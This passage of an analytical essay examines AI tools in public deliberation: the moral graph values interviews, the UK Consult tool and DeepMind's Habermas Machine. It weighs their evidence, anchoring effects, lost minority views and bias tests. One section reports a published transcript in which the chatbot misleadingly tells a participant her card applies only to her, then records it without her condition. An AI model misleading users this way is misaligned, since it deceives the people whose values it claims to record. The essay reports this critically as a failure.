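In the survey that followed, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% gave a favourable answer about fairness. Both results are self-reported. For the fairness question, participants saw their own card next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their card had ended up in a fair position. The abstract reports this as 89% who "thought the final moral graph was fair", though the question covered only three of the 85 cards. An appendix uses the same figure for people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but a participant could think her card's position was fair and still prefer her card.

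Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison groups of 300 people on Polis, a platform where participants vote on each other's short statements. The moral graph was rated higher on every question about legitimacy. But the moral graph participants had spent a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer, and may have been rating the conversation as much as the result. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

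### Finding a value or making one

In the same survey, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. This is good news if the chatbot helped them find words for values they already held, but we would expect the same answer if it had given them new values. Taylor himself thought that putting into words what matters to us partly changes it, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are identical. Their preferences also vary depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. If the wording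 of one survey question can influence a preference, a 15-minute interview with follow-up questions probably can too.

However, most of this research concerns choices between particular options, and Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values as relatively persistent. They also report that choosing changes people's preferences mainly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A participant's lifelong commitment to honesty would therefore probably survive the interview. Few people had ever considered how a chatbot should describe rioters' weapons, so participants are more likely to have formed their views on that question during the conversation.

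Participants approved their cards, but their approval is weaker evidence than it seems that the cards describe their values. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown as their choice.

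These were unfamiliar texts that people had little reason to care about. People do better with their own moral and political attitudes, but in the earlier experiments that Wu cites, they still caught only a third to a half of the reversals as they happened. In one of those experiments, the reversed attitudes then shifted how people intended to vote. So a participant's approval of a card shows that she accepts the wording, but not that she held the value before the interview. The same doubt applies when similar cards are merged. Of the participants asked, 95% said their merged card represented them well, which may mean that the software matched the cards correctly or that people accept anything close enough.

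The institute replies that participants said the cards expressed what they care about even better than their own first answers did. Klingefjord and colleagues add that the chatbot asks about choices people have actually made, and that it is hard to invent the details of a value one has never lived by. These are reasonable defences against slogans, but participants could also have preferred the cards because GPT-4 writes better than most people do in a chat window. People can also be wrong about their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often mentioned quality and personalisation, but neither predicted which emails they wanted AI to help with. A card may likewise list what someone would like to pay attention to rather than what they do pay attention to.

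### Controls that could separate the two

A second interview with a different interviewer would help show how much the cards depend on the interviewer. Suppose 100 residents each have two interviews about the park, a month apart. A judge sees a resident's first card and five cards from the second round, and has to pick the one from the same resident. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when the same chatbot conducts both rounds, but only 40% when another company's model conducts the second. Then the residents' answers clearly affect the cards, since 40% is well above chance, but much of what looked like a stable value depended on the interviewer.

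Retesting people with the same chatbot would not be enough, because they may keep a value that the first interview gave them. To detect this, a researcher could again randomly assign people to two versions of the system, one that looks for signs that they value independence and one that looks for signs that they value loyalty. A month later, both groups would answer the same questionnaire, written by neither chatbot.

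Other researchers have used parts of this design. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a role-playing game from which a language model infers players' values about privacy. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared their answers with predictions from the model and from versions given less background material. In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang had a model infer the values of 20 people from a month of casual chat. The results showed a moderate match with a standard 57-item questionnaire. The model overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

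A bias like that would matter for the moral graph. One of its leading cards on the abortion question, Faith-Anchored Personal Growth, emphasises a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. It ranks above a card about adhering to religious teaching. American participants voted for that order and may simply agree with it. But GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the story, and a model that favours self-direction would tend to make moving from religious teaching towards personal faith and conscience look wise.

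### Richer models of value

The group later expanded on what should count as a value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. If someone says they want to be healthy, an assistant with such a model might learn that they care about vitality and joy in exercise rather than living as long as possible. A ranking of options alone cannot distinguish that wish from a habit or an addiction.

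On their account, even a value that a resident first acquires in the interview can be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in her old one, as judged from her own perspective. But somebody has to check that she would still endorse it after further thought. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They direct this warning at systems that store values as free text, and they present the card format as a protection. The format filters out slogans, but it cannot show whether an item on the card came from the participant or GPT-4. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish real moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

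Testing has not kept up with the theory. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls thick models "still mostly theoretical", and its evidence about how participants respond to the moral graph still comes from the 2023 trial. In Klingefjord's funding proposal, *Wise AI*, the group planned to train a model and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the proposal's final report gives no results. The group released a model in 2024. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the model learned from synthetic conversations in which a series of prompts, rather than interviews with people, identified what deserved attention. It labels the parts of its answers that a value inspired so that users can see the values, but those values did not come from the public.

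The Meaning Alignment Institute has since become more ambitious. Its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes AI representatives that would negotiate for citizens in real time based on their core values. If an interview had introduced a value into a citizen's card, her representative would keep negotiating for it without asking her again.

### What the source and process tests find

The moral graph does better on the source test than most ways of combining opinions. An auditor can follow a winning card back to the conversations that produced it and count the votes behind each arrow. But GPT-4 writes the cards, proposes which ones to compare and supplies the argument for each change. The designers also exclude political commitments from the cards as ideology and look for something more personal underneath. The institute admits that if nothing is there, the chatbot "tends to find something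 else that really matters to the user". A resident may hold as a principle that councils should never build on public land, and the interview would turn it into something else.

The best evidence on the process test is a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues themselves published. A participant answered the abortion question by saying the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. Several questions later, the chatbot offered her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging people in other faiths would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. It asked whether she was now satisfied with the card, and she said no. It then narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered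 "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

The card in the transcript does not include her condition. The reassurance was also misleading, since the project aimed for one model for everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success at getting beneath an ideological answer, but it fails the process test because she gave her final approval after a false description of what the card was for. We cannot tell from one transcript how often this happened among 500 people.

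A council that used the method could tell residents that their cards may affect everyone, and let them leave without one. It could also show half the voters each story in reverse, with the character moving from Rooted Neighbours to Lasting Homes. If a majority found the character wiser in both versions, the votes would reflect the storytelling, so the software should draw no arrow.

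## An AI that summarises public consultations: the UK's Consult tool

Most people who comment on a government plan do so by typing into a form, and an official later reads a summary of the responses. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the civil service, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Such a tool might influence the official who reads the results, rather than the citizen who wrote the comment.

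That influence can work through a factual belief about what residents want. An official who wants to follow residents' priorities usually learns them from the summary. If the summary puts green space first, she may give green space more weight in her decision. A mistake about what residents said would then affect the decision just as a change in her own values would.

### From comments to counts

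DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a series of tasks for a language model, which in early 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the officials' part added, the process runs as follows:

1. The model adds background to each consultation question and labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It reads the responses in batches and proposes themes.
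3. It merges similar themes and rewords them to remove language that takes a side.
4. Officials review the list and may add, merge, split or rename themes.
5. The model assigns each response to any themes that fit and gives a reason.
6. Officials check assignments, and a dashboard shows how many responses each theme received.

The rewording in step 3 can group opposing views under one theme. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, a shopkeeper who thinks a ban would restrict choice and a parent who thinks advertising already distorts it could both be counted under "freedom of choice". The count shows how many people raised the subject, but an official needs the agree/disagree labels or the comments themselves to learn what they wanted.

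### How well it sorts

The evaluations mostly concern step 5. They use a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that a reviewer accepts) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a resident writes about rents, green space and traffic. The reviewer ticks all three themes, but Consult ticks only the first two. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average the F1 scores over all responses.

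Consult's first live use was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. Four officials worked on the themes, and six checked the assignment of themes to responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds.

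The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, then used Consult on more than 50,000 responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The largest test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses to the consultation's questions.

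| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Consult scores higher than people on these figures, but the comparison favours it because reviewers in the benefits test started from its answers. They saw the themes that Consult had ticked and changed what they disagreed with. Suppose each reviewer independently changes 27% of responses. Consult then matches any one reviewer on 73% of them, but two reviewers both leave only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% unchanged. Unless they often make the same corrections, they will match each other less than either matches Consult. The reviewers actually matched each other on 65% of responses, in an earlier phase, before officials had finished giving feedback on the themes.

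The government's announcement about the water review has a similar problem. It says Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The Department for Transport has a similar tool. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.93 when reviewers started from the tool's assignments, but 0.75 when people had sorted the responses without seeing them. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value, may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests used different questions. In an early test of Consult, a senior policy adviser decided which themes were right for each response. The AI's choices matched the senior adviser's 62%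 of the time, while those of two other advisers matched 70% to 73% of the time.

Consult therefore probably sorts responses a little less reliably than a good official, at a tiny fraction of the cost. In that early test, it took three minutes to do work that took people six hours. The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50% to 70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. This saving is smaller because officials still have to review themes and write the report. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests of Consult on only a small number of live consultations so far, with a wider rollout planned for 2027.

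### The same 100 comments under two lists

Even if a tool sorts every comment correctly, whoever writes the list of themes still makes the most important choice. Suppose a council receives 100 comments about a park, each raising one concern. One official keeps the themes narrow, and another merges some of them.

| Concern | Comments | Narrow list | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rents are too high | 30 | Affordable homes: 30 | Affordable homes: 30 |
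| Loss of trees and wildlife | 19 | Trees and wildlife: 19 | Green space: 36 (with play) |
| Nowhere for children to play | 17 | Play: 17 | Green space: 36 (with trees) |
| More traffic | 20 | Traffic: 20 | Traffic and access: 24 |
| Flooding | 10 | Flooding: 10 | Flooding: 10 |
| Loss of the only step-free path to the clinic | 4 | Step-free path: 4 | Traffic and access: 24 |

Councillors would read that residents' leading concern is affordable homes if they saw the narrow list, and green space if they saw the merged one. A third official could keep trees and play apart but combine traffic, flooding and the path as "infrastructure", which would then rank first with 34. The order of the concerns depends on how officials group them, yet F1 would be a perfect 1 in all three cases. An auditor could also trace every count back to real comments, as the source test requires, even though no resident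 said that trees and play belong together.

Officials in Scotland made a decision of this kind when they split a theme about "all protected characteristics", such as age or disability, into a separate theme for each characteristic. They wanted that detail for later decisions. Splitting the theme makes each group's concerns easier to see, but it also gives each new theme a smaller count and probably a lower rank.

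Small disagreements about how to sort responses can also change the order of themes. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult put theme A first with 318 responses, ahead of theme B with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues call the overall effect on rankings negligible, since no theme on that question moved more than one place. But an official who remembers only the leading concern would remember A from Consult's original results and B from the corrected ones.

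We know less about how much the lists themselves vary. The Department for Transport compared its tool's themes with lists that people had made separately. The tool found 124 of the 165 human themes (75%), and about half of its own themes had no human counterpart. Some of those may be errors, and others may be real concerns that the human analysts missed or thought minor. The department also cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which a model sorted responses using its own themes and people sorted them using theirs. The best F1 score was 0.45.

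### Rare objections

The merged list hides the four people who need the step-free path, although they may have the most to lose. Consult's evaluations suggest that it may miss comments like theirs. Reviewers in Scotland could mark a response as "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. They used the label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had probably recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one. Reviewers said they sometimes added "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative tone. They also found that the model's original, longer list had covered most of the missing concerns, so many were lost when the list was shortened.

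In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as "None of the above", or about 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main phase. Incubator for AI reasonably concludes that the list had missed no common theme. It also found that the rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41%) and those who did not (4.39%). This is useful evidence against bias between the two groups, but the list could still have missed a rare concern in both.

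When the incubator checked the rankings, it left out any theme mentioned in fewer than 5% of responses. On a question with 5,000 responses, that could exclude a concern shared by 249 people. The incubator gives a statistical reason, which is that a few extra mentions can move a rare theme many places. It also says that rare themes matter less to the overall interpretation, which is a value judgement about how much a small group should count.

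Research on AI summaries suggests that models make a similar judgement without being asked. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated an AI summary on how well it represented that opinion and on other qualities. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

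To test how well summaries represent minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, which scored lower by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

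Few of the people who felt they held a minority view held one that was actually rare. One person who felt alone in their view said only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain, which many others had also said. Another made the rare argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not feel unusual at all. A council that wanted to protect minority views would have to decide whether it meant views that few people hold or views that people feel alone in holding.

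These gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect). A short summary that gave every view space in proportion to its support would also represent rare views less well. The study included no human-written summaries, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better. Its models also wrote free-form summaries, whereas Consult counts every response that has a suitable theme. Still, overall scores stopped improving at about 100 opinions, so more input did not solve the problem of coverage. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) argues that standard measures of summary quality miss this kind of unfairness, and proposes checking which speakers' points appear in a summary of a debate.

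### Numbers or reasons

Makinson and colleagues describe the ranking of themes as "the key driver of policy recommendations". The Department for Transport's guidance gives less weight to how common a theme is. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share who mention a theme is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. A common theme is also not necessarily more important to the decision. The department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. The Scottish Government reported its results in similar terms, such as "many respondents", "some" and "strong support". These terms avoid false precision, but readers will still give more weight to a view held by "many" than to one held by "some".

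A report that put reasons first might open with the path to the clinic, because four people had identified a serious harm that nobody else had noticed. The Department for Transport's tool is designed to include such points as "golden insights", rare themes that may be highly relevant to policy. After human review, the lists for its live consultations contained 749 of these and 480 main themes. This is a sensible addition, although the model makes the first selection of what is relevant and officials can drop anything they consider unimportant.

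The water review dealt with the problem partly by having staff review stakeholders' submissions in detail by hand, as well as using Consult. DSIT had promised that officials would always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them, but 22 hours of checking comes to less than two seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so experts presumably checked a sample. A water company could therefore be more confident than a household that someone would read its response closely.

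### What people do without the tool

Human analysts also choose themes, merge them and decide what to put first. They usually build their list from a sample, and the Department for Transport recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of respondents raise a concern, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 200 will miss it 13% of the time. Consult at least processes every response before proposing themes. The Scottish officials thought this reduced bias, because the themes came from the responses rather than from what they expected to find.

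Nobody seems to know how much two human teams' lists would differ. The Department for Transport found no study that compared lists made by separate teams from the same responses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning* comes close, but with one person and one model instead of separate teams.

In that 2026 trial across 19 universities, a researcher and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separately identified six themes each in students' comments about AI learning aids. Their combined list had seven themes, so they agreed on about five. Students' opinions of a learning aid are probably easier to group than a town's objections to a building plan.

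Weinberg proposes that governments reject any AI tool that protects dissenting and uncommon contributions less well than human analysts do. Applying that rule would first require measuring how well human analysts protect them. The comparison should also cover more than one consultation, because a single model could drop the same kind of comment from hundreds of consultations a year.

DSIT says Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. That fits the view of Enríquez and colleagues that language models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions, but a resident still has no standard way to correct a summary that misplaces her comment. Weinberg would show people how the system categorised their comments and let them object. The four people who need the path could then see that their comments had been put under "Traffic and access", and tell the council that they were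 writing about getting to the clinic.

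## An AI that writes group statements: the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to propose statements that people who disagree might all accept, whereas a consultation summary only shows officials what residents think. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people can reach agreement through rational discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 UK residents and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

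The machine works like a caucus mediator, who meets each side in private before proposing terms. Members of a group give the machine their opinions and read the statements it writes, but never talk to each other.

### From private opinions to a shared statement

A round takes about 15 minutes and covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. According to the *Science* paper, it goes as follows:

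1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, spends five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The software treats the predictions as votes and finds the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
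5. The members rank these statements themselves, and their real votes decide which one becomes the group's initial statement.
6. Each member writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the initial statement and the winning revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The first was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and the second mainly on how they had ranked statements. The machine therefore searches for a statement that it predicts the group will endorse.

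### An election with five voters

Suppose five residents write to the machine about building homes on the park, and it drafts three statements instead of 16. "Homes" supports building on the park and planting new trees elsewhere. "Half" supports building on half of the park. "Depot" supports keeping the park and building on the disused depot. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
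|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Homes | Half | Depot |
| Ben | Homes | Half | Depot |
| Carol | Half | Depot | Homes |
| Dev | Depot | Half | Homes |
| Ewa | Depot | Half | Homes |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Carol, Dev and Ewa prefer Half to Homes, and Asha, Ben and Carol prefer Half to Depot, so Half wins both comparisons by 3 to 2. Half therefore wins the election, because it beats each of the other statements. The method has further rules for cases where no statement does. If only first choices counted, Homes and Depot would tie with two votes each and Half would come last. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, as two versions of Homes that differed by a few words would in a count of first choices.

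Half wins although only Carol likes it best. Compromises often win without being most people's first choice, but half a park may be too small for either purpose. The designers deliberately chose rankings, which do not record how strongly anyone feels. A 2022 version added up scores for how much each person would agree with a statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding scores assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate.

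The result also depends on the predicted rankings. If the model wrongly puts Depot above Half in Carol's ranking, Depot beats each of the others by 3 to 2. Carol could still vote for Half in step 5, but only if the software shows it to her. Tessler and colleagues recognise that the model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which the 2024 version did not do.

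### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The machine had a modest lead over amateurs. This experiment involved 439 of the 5,734 people who took part across all the experiments. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words to the amateurs' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

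Chinchilla is very weak by today's standards, so these results are a poor guide to how well a current system would write. But a larger, newer model can still do worse without Chinchilla's special training, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when given the same job.

Participants chose the revised statement over the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might simply prefer a second draft that they have worked on, so the researchers tested the effect of the critiques in a further experiment with 245 people. Participants ranked revised statements higher when the machine had received the critiques than when it had not.

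The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on each side. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, one split 4 to 1 scores 60, and a unanimous one scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

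Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not rise. The *Science* paper's summary says they "directly exchanged views", which suggests a conversation, but they could not reply to each other. The experiment therefore shows that the machine produced more agreement than silent reading, but it doesn't show whether the machine would produce more than an ordinary discussion.

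In 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet when they had to pick the best expression of their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion two-thirds of the time. The machine may have put their views into words better than they could in five minutes, as participants in the moral graph trial said of their values cards, or some of them may have changed their minds without noticing.

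### Whose values end up in the statement

Group statements are full of value claims, because they describe what "we believe" and what the country should do. The machine therefore fails a literal reading of the content test in almost every round, as would any human mediator who did the job properly. The source test is more useful here because it depends on whether those values came from the group.

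The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with a proposal. If opponents are at 0, supporters are at 1, and 29% of the group are opponents (the average minority size), a statement that gives everyone equal weight will fall at 0.71. The machine's initial statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, almost exactly its share of the group. After the critiques, the minority's weight rose to 0.36, which would put the revised statement at 0.64. People in the minority apparently objected to the first draft and got some of what they wanted.

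Although the statements moved towards the minority, the participants' own views tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that this happened because participants had seen more statements on the majority's side.

A position on this line also doesn't show a resident's reasons. Someone who opposes the homes because of the trees may have the same score as someone who opposes them because they need the step-free path to the clinic. A revised statement could give opponents of the homes more weight than their numbers justify and still not mention the path.

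On the same measure, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. But the source test also requires a trail from each value to something a participant said, which the machine does not provide. If it writes that "everyone deserves access to nature", the phrase may combine three residents' comments or may come from its training data. Tessler and colleagues point out that common ground often requires framings that go beyond the original opinions. A good mediator would also use such framings, but the main evidence that a new phrase expresses the members' values is then their approval of it.

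### The assembly and the bias test

For the last experiment, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies. The foundation recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Most of the other participants came from an online recruitment platform, although some later accounts, such as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), describe all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.

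The 200 met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
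| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not change, and a shift against free childcare from birth was too small to distinguish from chance.

Strikingly, a minority position on asylum became a majority one after about an hour. If an official assembly had produced this shift, ministers would want to know why. A factual briefing cannot explain it, because this assembly left out the expert evidence stage. Participants may have included facts or false claims in their own opinions, and the machine did not check them.

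The *Science* paper states in its summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The test behind this claim supports a weaker conclusion. For each group, the researchers calculated what share of the machine's statements were more favourable to a position than the group's median opinion. They then checked whether more people moved towards the position in groups with a higher share. The estimated link was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 and a P value of 0.152. If no link existed, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test did not find a statistically significant link, but it does not show that there is none.

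A rough calculation shows that the test could have missed a large effect from bias. Plausible values for the link run from −0.03 to 0.25, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the machine favoured easier asylum entry in all of its statements instead of half of them, the predicted effect would be half of the estimated link, so an extra 5.5% of people would move in that direction. At the top of the range, an extra 12.5% would. Support for easier entry rose by 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect from bias and, at the extreme, with an effect as large as the whole shift.

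Measurement error weakens the test further. The software's scores for people's opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions people reported, so they captured less than half of the variation in those positions. Errors like these usually make a real link look smaller than it is.

The test also relies on differences between groups, so it could miss a slant that all the statements share. If the machine put compassion for refugees first and pressure on housing second in every group's statement, all the groups might move in the same direction. The statements could even sit exactly at the median, since the order of the reasons need not change the position a statement takes. A uniform slant is also the most worrying kind in a system that a whole country might use.

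Some evidence favours the machine. Four of the five shifts would usually count as moves to the left, but greater support for national pride would not, so a simple political slant doesn't explain all five. The researchers also found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. They suggest that the procedure itself brings people together, whoever writes the statement. This is plausible, but members of those groups had also read the machine's statement. Convergence within groups also does little to explain why so many separate groups moved towards easier asylum entry.

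On the effect test, people's attitudes changed, but we don't know how much of that change the machine caused. A better experiment would randomly assign some groups in the assembly to human mediators only and others to a second machine built on a different company's model, then compare how much attitudes changed in each set of groups.

Even that would not show whether anyone's values had changed. A person who changed their mind about asylum may have given compassion more weight or come to believe that fewer people would arrive. A question about foreign aid could help distinguish these explanations, as the question about the depot did for the park.

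### Agreement as the goal

Some critics doubt that democracy should aim for agreement, as the machine does, and better statistics would not answer their objection. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues that the designers made a political choice when they set this goal, before anyone began to deliberate. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that listening cannot resolve. On this view, democracy lets people who lose a decision keep their standing, so that they can oppose it and try to reverse it later. If the council builds on the park, a clear record of Dev and Ewa's objections may serve them better than a paragraph that all five residents signed.

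The machine's name has also drawn criticism. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who deliberate must be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. This does not mean deliberation should end in agreement, and Habermas has even called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who thinks optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion.

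Palomo Hernández also objects to how the designers chose the questions. They wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One of the examples asks whether it would be good to "further increase taxes for corporations", which suggests that these taxes have already gone up a lot. Participants had no say in what they discussed. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but a council could easily avoid the problem by letting residents propose the questions.

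*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that participants' rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine produced wording that nobody minded. Suppose the machine had drafted a fourth statement, "The town should use its land in a way that benefits everyone." All five residents might endorse it, but it wouldn't help the council decide what to do with the park.

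In their reply, Tessler and colleagues say that "common ground" can mean something that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they do not all believe it. This can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise or reject. They also admit that a machine seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce something short and bland.

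This reply works better as a plan for future systems than as a defence of the 2024 machine, which could describe a disagreement but would select that description only if it predicted that members would rank it highly. The critics also overstate their case when they say the machine treats a lack of agreement as failure, because its election always produces a winner, even if every member dislikes all the candidate statements. A council could therefore publish how strongly each side endorsed the winning statement and ask the machine for a second statement on what still divides them.

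The goal of agreement also matters for the process test. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements and could criticise them, so its influence was not hidden in the ordinary sense. But they saw only a few of the drafts, which the machine had selected by predicting what they would endorse. Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence would apply to a system that used whatever wording won approval, whether or not it gave people good reasons. The designers guarded against this to some extent by also training the machine on quality ratings. A stricter safeguard would be to show residents a few of the rejected drafts, including the one each side would have liked best.

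### People who never meet

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who had earlier criticised DeepMind's "Democratic AI", asks us to imagine people in separate pods making policy through a machine. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra denies that this is deliberation. When people argue face to face, their anger or distress can help others understand what they value, and they may come to trust someone they still disagree with. The 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants gained respect for their opponents.

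Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy. They say experiments are needed to find out whether a good proposal requires them. But privacy lets people be honest without worrying about how they look to the rest of the group. A comparison between mediation and meetings should also include everyone who is affected by a decision but would never get a seat at a meeting. For the park, the realistic alternative to collecting the views of 5,000 residents by machine may be a meeting attended by the 40 who are free on a Tuesday evening.

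Participants usually reported feeling that they had influenced the result, and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The first finding is encouraging, but the second is weaker evidence, because people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased, and the Habermas Machine selects statements that are likely to win agreement.

Sætra sees a similar danger in the machine's apparent neutrality, because people may examine a statement less carefully if they believe it is neutral. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues regard this as a strength, and suggest that a human facilitator could edit and use the machine's drafts. Researchers could test Sætra's concern by giving everyone the same statement but telling half of them that a machine wrote it and the other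 half that a neighbour did. If the first group found fewer faults, the label alone would be influencing them.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* warns that some groups may be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. If those groups avoided an assembly because it used the machine, the assembly would no longer represent the public, even if the machine treated every participant fairly.

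### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

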